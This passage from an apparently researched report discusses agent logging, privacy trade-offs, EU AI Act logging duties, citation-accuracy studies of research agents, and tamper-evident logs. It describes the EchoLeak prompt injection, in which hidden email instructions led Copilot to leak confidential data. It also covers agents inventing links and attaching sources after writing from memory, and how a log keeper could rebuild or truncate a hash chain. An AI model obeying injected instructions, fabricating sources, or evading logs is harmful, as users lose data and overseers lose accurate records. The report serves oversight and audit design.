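A company may also lose control over how long it keeps its logs. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted the conversations as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to millions of people who had no part in the case.

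Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected, since OpenAI did not store their conversations. The order also left out ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, although OpenAI did store those conversations. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

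Both sides had a point. The publishers could not recover deleted conversations, and only OpenAI held the evidence. But the users had relied on a deletion policy that a court could suspend without consulting them. A court can exempt stored conversations from such an order, as this one did, but only unrecorded conversations are certain to be unaffected.

Another, less admirable reason for firms to record little is that their records can count against them. Wityak has seen companies hurt their standing with regulators and insurers by writing down that they needed a safeguard and then failing to install it. She advises them to keep making records, and to note why they postponed a measure and what protects them in the meantime. A company that cites privacy as its reason for deleting logs may be protecting itself rather than the people in the logs.

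### Ways to hold less, and what investigators lose

Privacy measures differ in what they take away from an investigator, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

The simplest measure is to leave data out. The purchasing firm could log which filing the researcher agent fetched and when, but not the manager's conversation with the planner. A thief who got into the log then couldn't read that conversation. The risk is that the firm later needs something it left out. If the supplier claimed that the manager had asked for an unfavourable report, for example, the firm couldn't use the log to check what the manager had said.

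Redaction replaces sensitive details with placeholders before the log is stored. Passwords are easy to redact because an investigator needs to know which account the agent used but hardly ever needs the password. Personal details are harder to redact because an investigator may need them. In the example of the office agent whose email disclosed confidential information, a log with that information blacked out could not show whether the complaint was true. Consistent placeholders help. If "customer 17" appears in both the database query and the email, an investigator can see that the details moved from one to the other without learning who the customer is. Redaction software can also miss sensitive details, and a firm may not find out until somebody steals the log.

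A firm can keep a document's fingerprint and discard the document. This would work well for the revenue claim, because an investigator who obtained both versions of the filing could compute their fingerprints and see which one the researcher agent had read. But a fingerprint is useless if nobody else still has the document, and changing a single character prevents a match, so fingerprints work badly for web pages. They also protect short values poorly. Anyone could compute the fingerprints of every percentage from 0% to 100% and find the one that matches, unless the firm mixes in a secret value first.

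Under limited retention, a firm keeps everything and then deletes it on a schedule. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. A firm can also suspend deletion when a complaint arrives. Limited retention works for harms that somebody notices quickly, but it would fail for the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues describe, whose bias might take years to appear.

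Graded access loses the least evidence. Engineers could see timings and errors, the firm's own investigators could see a redacted trace, and an outside investigator could open the full log with permission. The outside investigator then depends on whoever grants permission, who may be slow or have something to hide. Because the full log still exists, graded access does little to protect it from theft or a court order.

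A sensible firm would combine several of these measures. It could remove passwords from every entry, keep fingerprints of public documents, and store the full content of consequential actions for a limited time and restrict who can read it. An investigator would still have most of what they needed to examine the supplier's complaint, provided it arrived before the deletion date.

### What to keep for an incident investigation

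Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan propose such a compromise in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They say developers and deployers should put some information in an incident report and retain other information to share with investigators on request.

| Information | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers |
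| The system | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and settings that are not sensitive | Documentation of training, evaluation and risk measures, and a log of changes for each new version |
| The tools | What each tool does, its version, how users gain access to it, and what it collects about them | Attempted actions, the data returned, how the agent gained access, errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after its use |

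This proposal is closer to recording everything than to recording less. As concessions to privacy, it doesn't require developers to keep the logs indefinitely, and it lets only investigators see them in full. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer when harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

Some approved customers have zero-retention agreements, under which developers store nothing by default, so a full investigation of an incident may be impossible. Strict rules about who qualifies could reduce some kinds of incident, such as deliberate misuse, but would not help when an honest customer's agent makes a mistake.

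Ezell and colleagues' case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public notices do not explain why the assistant obeyed, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause. Ezell and colleagues would want to see the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. Microsoft may well have all of these, but a firm with no duty to share its logs can keep excellent ones and leave everyone else no better informed.

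The proposal depends on voluntary cooperation wherever regulators don't require it. No dedicated secure system exists for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. Regulators may lack the expertise to interpret the logs they receive, while outside experts who could interpret them have no access.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act settles part of the argument for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

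Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. In both cases other EU or national law can set a different period, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular.

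Article 12 requires much less than a record of every action. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Logs for those systems must include the period of each use, the database consulted, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article also does not require hash chains or signatures.

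Many agents are not covered. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk uses include employment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that writes reports on corporate suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the purchasing firm could delete the agent's logs after a week without breaking these articles. The hiring agent would be covered, but six months is too short to reveal a bias that takes years to appear. Whether its logs are kept longer would depend on how somebody interprets "appropriate to the purpose".

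The duties are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. It also reports that a system already in service when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start using a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties as long as it did not change the agent's design significantly.

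The standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, describes common requirements for recording events and a model for the information in them. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists it as a final draft.

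Even after publication, an international standard isn't enough to show that a company complies with the Act. Authorities presume that a company meets a duty only if it follows the corresponding harmonised European standard, which the European Commission must formally recognise. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act concerns quality management. The European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, more than fifteen months late. Another delay of that length would leave companies to decide for themselves what an adequate log contains for most of the first year of those duties.

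## Do the cited sources support the claims?

Citations help the purchasing committee only if they are good, and nobody can tell that by looking at the page. The source may not exist, because models sometimes invent web addresses. It may be about something else, or it may be relevant but not support the claim. It may also support the claim even though the system never used it. A reader with an internet connection can check for the first three problems, but checking whether the system used the source requires access to the system.

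The supplier's revenue claim would pass all four tests and still be wrong because of the restatement, so even a perfect score would not show that a report is true.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually report one or both of two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have the support of their citations. Citation precision, which some papers call citation accuracy, is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Suppose an agent answers a question about another supplier with five claims and six citations:

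| Claim | Citation | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| It employs 900 people | Annual filing | The filing gives 900 |
| It opened a factory in Poland in 2024 | Press release | The release announces the opening |
| | Trade article | An article about battery prices |
| Its safety certificate is valid until 2028 | Certificate register | The register gives 2026 |
| One customer accounts for 40% of its sales | None | |
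| It has no debt | Annual filing | The filing confirms this |
| | News site | The address does not exist |

Three of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Five of the citations lead to a real page, and four lead to a relevant one.

A developer could raise either number without improving the answer. Deleting the three bad citations would bring precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Deleting every citation except the first would also bring precision to 100% but cut recall to 20%. Attaching every retrieved page to every sentence would probably raise recall and sharply lower precision. A study that reports only precision can therefore give a high score to a system that leaves most of its claims without a source.

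### Search engines in 2023 and research agents in 2025

The early evidence concerns search engines that answer questions in prose. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports human judgements of the citations from four such engines. Precision, the share of citations that support their statements, ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% and averaged 74.5%. Recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. The use of human judges is an advantage over most later studies, but the engines were much simpler than current research agents.

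*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search for many minutes and write long reports. Experts in 22 fields wrote 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model then extracted each statement from the reports with the web address it cited, merged duplicates, and judged whether the page's text supported the statement. The table gives the results for four commercial agents in April and May 2025. Its last column is estimated from the other two.

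| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | About 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | About 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | About 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | About 12 |

At these rates, a report with 50 citations would contain between 5 and 11 bad ones. Du and colleagues also tested models with ordinary web search, whose accuracy ranged from 39% to 94%. The most accurate of these would produce about 3 bad citations in 50.

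The low scores are hard to interpret because Du and colleagues scored a task as zero when the system cited nothing. A system could therefore score 50% by citing poorly in every answer, or by citing perfectly in half of its answers and not at all in the rest.

### Links that lead nowhere

A program can test whether a link works without understanding the page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten models and agents had written for DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as stale, meaning that the page had existed and then disappeared. If it had none, they counted the link as invented. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed,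 and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented.

The Gemini agent had the highest rates. Its reports averaged 113 links, about 15 of which were invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with ordinary search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But the Gemini agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its own, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The difference may therefore reflect one product more than agents in general.

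Dead links may also explain many of the Gemini agent's unsupported citations in DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of its links failed, and Du and colleagues judged 18.6% of its citations unsupported. The close match is partly coincidence, because the studies count differently and some pages may have disappeared between the two checks.

The split between stale and invented links is less certain than the total. A real page that the archive never copied counts as invented, which raises the rate of invented links, although Rao and colleagues describe that rate as a lower bound. They leave out pages that block automated visitors, since nearly all of these worked in a browser.

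In a second test, three models with web search answered expert questions in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% failed. The failure rate was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Dead links seem largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations before finishing. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

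The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links, although most of a sample of these worked in a browser. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead. More importantly, the researchers did not test whether the new links supported the claims, so replacing an invented address with a working link to an unrelated page would have counted as a success.

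### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the citations from 14 models had working links, were relevant and supported the claims. The researchers, who work for PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave each model a search tool and instructions on how to cite. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page covered the claim's topic and whether it supported the specific facts. A fact counted as a failure if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure.

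| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The other commercial models fell within the same ranges. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly failed to produce a cited report.

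This pattern can mislead readers, because someone who clicks a few links and skims the pages will nearly always find a real page about the right subject and will probably trust the report more. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5.

These scores are much lower than those in DeepResearch Bench, but this doesn't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another set of tests for research agents, warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for different settings, model versions and definitions. Here the definitions differ a lot. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues' program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. An earlier sentence can therefore count as a failure even if the citation belongs only to the last one. For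 the relevance test, the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps two printed pages. The paper doesn't say whether this limit also applied to the support test. If it did, the judge would have missed any figure deep inside a 200-page filing.

The comparison also seems to use fewer questions than the 130 that Onweller and colleagues report. The shares of questions on which the models produced a cited report include 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, and no whole number of questions out of 130 gives those percentages. All of the reported shares would fit 30 questions per model.

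### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls and measured how often the cited pages supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports the average fall as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points.

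Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. A model that has read a hundred passages is more likely to mix up which one contained which fact. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Another possible explanation is that a deeper search may produce a longer report, with more specific claims and more uncited sentences, which the program assigns to the next citation. The starting figures are also uncertain, because a model that makes two tool calls can cite only a few pages, and the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure.

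Still, both models declined over the range, and more than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. An agent with a bigger search budget may not cite its sources more accurately, so the purchasing firm would do better to test its own agent at several settings.

### Which agent introduced the error

Onweller and colleagues score only the citations that a report contains, so their figures don't show how many claims lack one. *DREAM* (2026) suggests that missing citations can be the larger problem. It gives two open-source research agents, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, scores of 4.78 and 1.03 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to any source. Smolagents still scored higher than the other two agents in the comparison for factuality and writing quality. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which produced cited reports for 93% of Onweller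 and colleagues' questions when its instructions required citations. Whether an agent cites its sources therefore seems to depend a lot on the software and instructions around the model.

In a system with several agents, the next step is to find the agent that lost the citation. Hirsch and colleagues measured recall in three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, then traced each failure to its origin. They start by comparing a sentence in the final report with the input the last agent received before writing it. If that agent made one of the four mistakes in their scheme, such as dropping a citation, they attribute the failure to it. If not, they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and keep working backward until they find a mistake or reach an original document.

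| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's own output in AI-Q, they found mistakes in 71% of the researcher's sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents and assembles the report, still looks like the main source of mistakes, partly because much of what a researcher agent writes never reaches the report.

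The method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share of the blame, because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. Suppose a researcher agent invents a number and attaches a real source to it, and the orchestrator then copies the number but drops the citation. The orchestrator would get all the blame, although the researcher's mistake was worse. A firm using the method to decide what to fix would need to look at both sets of figures.

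Agents that summarised one document at a time had mistake rates between 0.9% and 14.9%, compared with 62% when an AI-Q agent summarised several search results together. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, the orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Such citations would pass a check for working links and often a check for relevance.

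Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original documents instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are between 3 and 4 points, so chance could account for some of the gain in recall. But the changes are simple, and the quality of the reports stayed about the same.

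### Claims first, sources afterwards

A citation can pass every test a reader could apply and still misrepresent where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that fits.

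This can happen easily because a model writes one token at a time, so the sentence is already complete when the model adds the citation. For example, a model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which it learned in training, and then cite the passage with the most similar words. The citation is wrong if that passage only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the passage does say that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct, but nobody who sees only the output can tell that the model didn't need the passage to write the sentence.

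Wallat and colleagues devised the test behind the Joker example and ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The phrases the researchers copied into other passages were usually two to four tokens long. They reasoned that if the model had relied on the meaning of the original source, it should not cite another passage just because the phrase had been added there.

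| Where the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that it had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that it had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random passage | 12% |

The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the passage without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan included one when they repeated the test on a smaller model. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Without the phrase, the model cited these passages somewhere in the answer in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the answer already cited. With the phrase, the figure was 79% to 90%. When they counted only citations attached to the same claim, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

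The two studies are easier to compare on passages the model had not cited, because the control rate there is zero. On questions from the same collection, Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of 14%, while Wallat and colleagues found 57%. For random passages the results were close, at 11% and 12%. The studies used different models, phrases and counting rules, and neither study explains the fourfold difference. The problem seems real, but its size is quite uncertain.

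Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same small model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 points or more. The result is not surprising, since the rewards didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. But the agents had to answer from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so they may behave differently in normal use.

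The moved citations could also have a less worrying cause, which is that the model was following its instructions clumsily. The prompt limited the model to the passages provided, and the altered passage does contain the phrase the researchers added. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check the cases by hand.

If an agent writes from memory and then finds matching sources, an investigator who treats its citations as a record of what it read could draw the wrong conclusion. A committee member who only wants to know whether revenue fell doesn't need to worry about this. But it also matters for the firm's future reports, because such an agent may do well on facts that rarely change but is likely to miss recent ones, such as a restated filing.

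### How far automatic judges agree with people

Apart from the 2023 study of search engines, most of the figures on how often sources support claims come from language models, because people could not read so many pages. The models' judgments therefore need checking too.

| Study | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 100 pairs of statements and pages | The judge agreed with 96% of people's "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts |
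| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences, with six possible labels | The method chose the same label as people for 76% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Between 50 and 100 of the judge's verdicts | The paper gives no rate of agreement |

Errors of the size that Du and colleagues found hardly change an agent's average score. If 80% of an agent's citations support their claims, the judge would accept 96% of those and 8% of the rest, for a reported score of 78.4%. Individual verdicts are less reliable. The judge would flag the remaining 21.6% of citations as unsupported, but about one in seven of those would be fine. For an agent with a true accuracy of 94%, about four in ten flagged citations would be fine, so it is more important for a person to check flagged citations before acting on them when the agent is more accurate.

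The 76% agreement in Hirsch and colleagues' study is lower partly because their task is harder, since it involves identifying what kind of mistake an agent made as well as whether it made one. Some labels will match by luck, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.62 between the method and people, and 0.71 between two people working separately, so even trained readers disagree fairly often about whether a sentence goes further than its source. The 76% figure is based on only 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%.

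Model judges may also be biased towards text like their own, as Onweller and colleagues warn. Du and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge a Gemini agent, and Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge a system that runs on GPT-5 models. DeepResearch Bench shows no obvious sign of this bias, since the Gemini agent came third of four for citation accuracy, but neither study tested for it directly.

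The evidence for the judges' accuracy is strong enough to show that unsupported citations are common, but not to establish small differences between systems. This is especially true of Onweller and colleagues' study, because outside readers cannot tell how often its judge was wrong.

### What no benchmark covers

A report's claims may depend on documents, tool results, stored notes and messages between agents, but most tests examine only one part of the path from these sources to the claims. Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmarks and found none that covers the complete provenance chain. By their definition, the chain runs from evidence and tool outputs, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects outside the system, and any repair.

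Only four entries in the catalogue have full labels showing which evidence supports an output, including ALCE, the set of citation tests from 2023. None of those four covers tool calls. Most entries that cover tool calls test whether agents complete tasks, resist attacks or follow rules. Neither group would fully test the ranking in the supplier report. A benchmark for that would have to test whether the calculation supports the ranking, whether the agent passed the right numbers to the tool, and whether the filing supports the 12%.

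Wang, Zhang and colleagues selected the works in the catalogue by following references from 15 starting works, and no second person independently checked their coding. The catalogue omits DeepResearch Bench, so it could also have missed a more complete benchmark. It also omits Hirsch and colleagues' tracing method, which follows claims across several agents and so covers more of the chain than most methods. But that method uses a model rather than a person to label sentences as wrong.

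To close the gap, researchers would have to release runs with labels for how each step and artefact relates to the others, as well as write more test questions. People can reasonably disagree about those labels. If an agent received a passage that it didn't need, one annotator might record a dependency and another might not. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest three ways to score a system despite such disagreement: accept any of several defensible graphs, give more weight to links on which more annotators agree, or keep only the links necessary to explain the output. They don't choose between them, and they report that the work they surveyed has no agreed definition even for the completeness of a trace.

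## Can the record be trusted?

A reader can check a citation by opening the source, but an investigator often has nothing to compare a log with. How far the log can be trusted depends on its integrity (nobody changed it afterwards), completeness (it leaves nothing out) and accuracy (every entry was true when the software wrote it). Cryptography can secure integrity and helps with part of completeness, but it can't make the entries accurate.

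Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cite an international auditing standard that separates "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the record includes every event). Research on agents has paid little attention even to integrity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-protected traces, and Nian and colleagues found such protection in only two of the approaches they compared.

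### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion. This protects against accidents and ordinary users, but an administrator can often switch the restriction off or replace the whole file. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore assume that whoever keeps the log is completely untrustworthy. Nobody can stop such a log keeper from destroying the records it holds, so their methods aim to let others detect any tampering.

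These methods compute fingerprints with a program called a hash function. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two texts that have the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

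A toy hash function shows how this works on three records of the supplier run. Each record is a two-digit number: 44 for the revenue from the archive, 12 for the fall that the researcher agent passed to the calculation tool, and 02 for the rank that the tool returned. The function joins the previous fingerprint to the record, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 11.

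| Record | Original log | After someone changes 44 to 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue from the archive | 1144 gives 77 | 1146 gives 79 |
| 2. Fall passed to the tool | 7712 gives 49 | 7912 gives 55 |
| 3. Rank returned by the tool | 4902 gives 52 | 5502 gives 70 |

The change makes it look as if the archive supplied the restated figure. To catch it, a checking program recomputes every fingerprint from the start and compares the results with the log. If the forger edited only the first record, the program gets 79 where the log has 77. If the forger also replaced the 77, the mismatch appears at the second record, where the program gets 55 and the log has 49. To pass the check, the forger has to replace every later fingerprint too. Ojewale and colleagues' checking program works this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

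The toy function has only 97 possible results, so it would be useless in practice. Their software uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with 2²⁵⁶ possible results.

### Why a chain needs an outside witness

A forger who holds the whole log can replace every later fingerprint in moments, because anyone can compute the hash function without a secret. The rebuilt chain of 79, 55 and 70 is consistent, so a checker who has only the log will find nothing wrong with it.

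Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the last of three records, the first two still have the correct fingerprints, 77 and 49, and neither shows that a third existed. Removing a record from the middle would break the chain, unless the forger rebuilt the rest of it.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from a fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A thief who edits a signed log therefore can't sign the new fingerprints. But if the purchasing firm holds the key, it can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Signatures on individual records also don't show whether someone has removed records from the end of the log.

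An older method by Schneier and Kelsey protects earlier log entries if an attacker takes over the machine that keeps the log. The attacker cannot read entries made before the takeover or change them without detection. Crosby and Wallach point out that methods of this type assume the log keeper was honest until the takeover. These methods are little help if the firm that runs the log is under suspicion.

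An outside party that holds copies of the fingerprints can detect both rebuilding and cutting. Suppose the purchasing firm's software sends an auditor the message "three records, last fingerprint 52" as soon as the run ends. A rebuilt chain would end in 70, and a shortened one would have two records and end in 49, so neither would match the message. One fingerprint covers all the records before it, and the auditor doesn't need to see their contents. Crosby and Wallach mention that a log keeper could also publish its fingerprints in a newspaper.

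Depositing a fingerprint protects only the records made before the deposit. A firm that deposits one every evening can still rewrite that day's records in the afternoon. Someone also has to compare the records with the fingerprint, because a log keeper who knows that nobody will check is free to change them.

A dishonest log keeper might also give the auditor one version of the log and the supplier another. The auditor and supplier can detect this by comparing their fingerprints. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a post by the programmer Russ Cox, adds that a log keeper who deceives one recipient has to maintain the false version forever, because that recipient will expect every later log to include the entries it has already seen. If the log keeper signed both versions, it can hardly deny the contradiction without claiming that someone broke into its system.

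Nian and colleagues' four-level integrity scale ranks hash chains above append-only storage and digital signatures highest. The scale is a reasonable guide to technique, but it doesn't account for who controls the log. A signed log would get the top grade even if the purchasing firm held the only key and the only copy. An unsigned hash chain with hourly deposits at an outside auditor would get a lower grade, although the firm would find it much harder to falsify. Zhao and colleagues' test is better in this respect because it requires checking the log against a fingerprint that another party holds.

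### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

An outsider needs a lot of data to check a single record in a hash chain, because the check requires everything between that record and the latest fingerprint. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the average at 40 million fingerprints, or about 800 megabytes. Their own system, which uses a tree of fingerprints, could prove the same thing in about 3 kilobytes.

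Such a tree is called a Merkle tree. The software computes a fingerprint for each record, then one for each pair of fingerprints, then one for each pair of those, until a single top fingerprint remains. For four records, the calculation is

top = H( H( H(r₁) ‖ H(r₂) ) ‖ H( H(r₃) ‖ H(r₄) ) ).

To prove that r₂ is in the log, the log keeper provides r₂ and two fingerprints, H(r₁) and the combined fingerprint of r₃ and r₄. The checker computes H(r₂), joins it to H(r₁), and takes the fingerprint of the result. The checker then joins that to the combined fingerprint of r₃ and r₄ and takes the fingerprint again. If the result matches the top fingerprint that the log keeper deposited earlier, r₂ was in the log at the time of the deposit.

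Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records therefore needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In a dispute, the purchasing firm could show the supplier the record of the filing request, prove that it belongs to the log, and keep the other records private.

Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a version of the tree that can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Once part of the tree is full, later records don't change its fingerprint. The log keeper can therefore supply a small set of fingerprints from which a checker recomputes the top fingerprints for both days. If both match the deposited ones, nobody has altered or removed any of yesterday's records. Google's Chrome browser already relies on public logs of this general kind to check some of the certificates that identify websites. Speed is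 unlikely to be a problem for agents, since Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core.

The tree of fingerprints can also help show that a set of records is complete. Suppose the software marks every refused request when it enters the log. Each branch of the tree is then marked if any record under it is marked, and the fingerprints cover the marks as well. An investigator who asks for all the refusals receives them with proof that the omitted branches contain no others. The proof covers only refusals that were logged with the right mark.

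### Actions that never reached the log

No field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded, so *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as an explicit "non-goal". Its design combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside deposits, and it guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but not that it receives them all.

Records can go missing without any tampering. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which several programs wrote to the same log at once. With two programs, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight, 31.32% did. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently unless someone counted them separately. A hash chain computed only from the surviving records would still pass every check. These rates come from one system and may be much lower in a database designed for simultaneous writing, but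 planner, researcher and writer agents that share a log file could easily lose records in the same way.

To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. Every external email has to pass through a mail gateway with its own log, which the auditor compares with the agent's log. An email that appears only in the gateway's log is missing from the agent's, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have left the firm.

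In the supplier run, an auditor could check the requests for filings against the data vendor's log, and the delivery of the report against a mail gateway's records. The calculation tool probably runs on the firm's own machine, with no outside record, so whether that part of the log is complete depends on the harness. Even if two logs match perfectly, an action could have bypassed both.

### Entries that were false from the start

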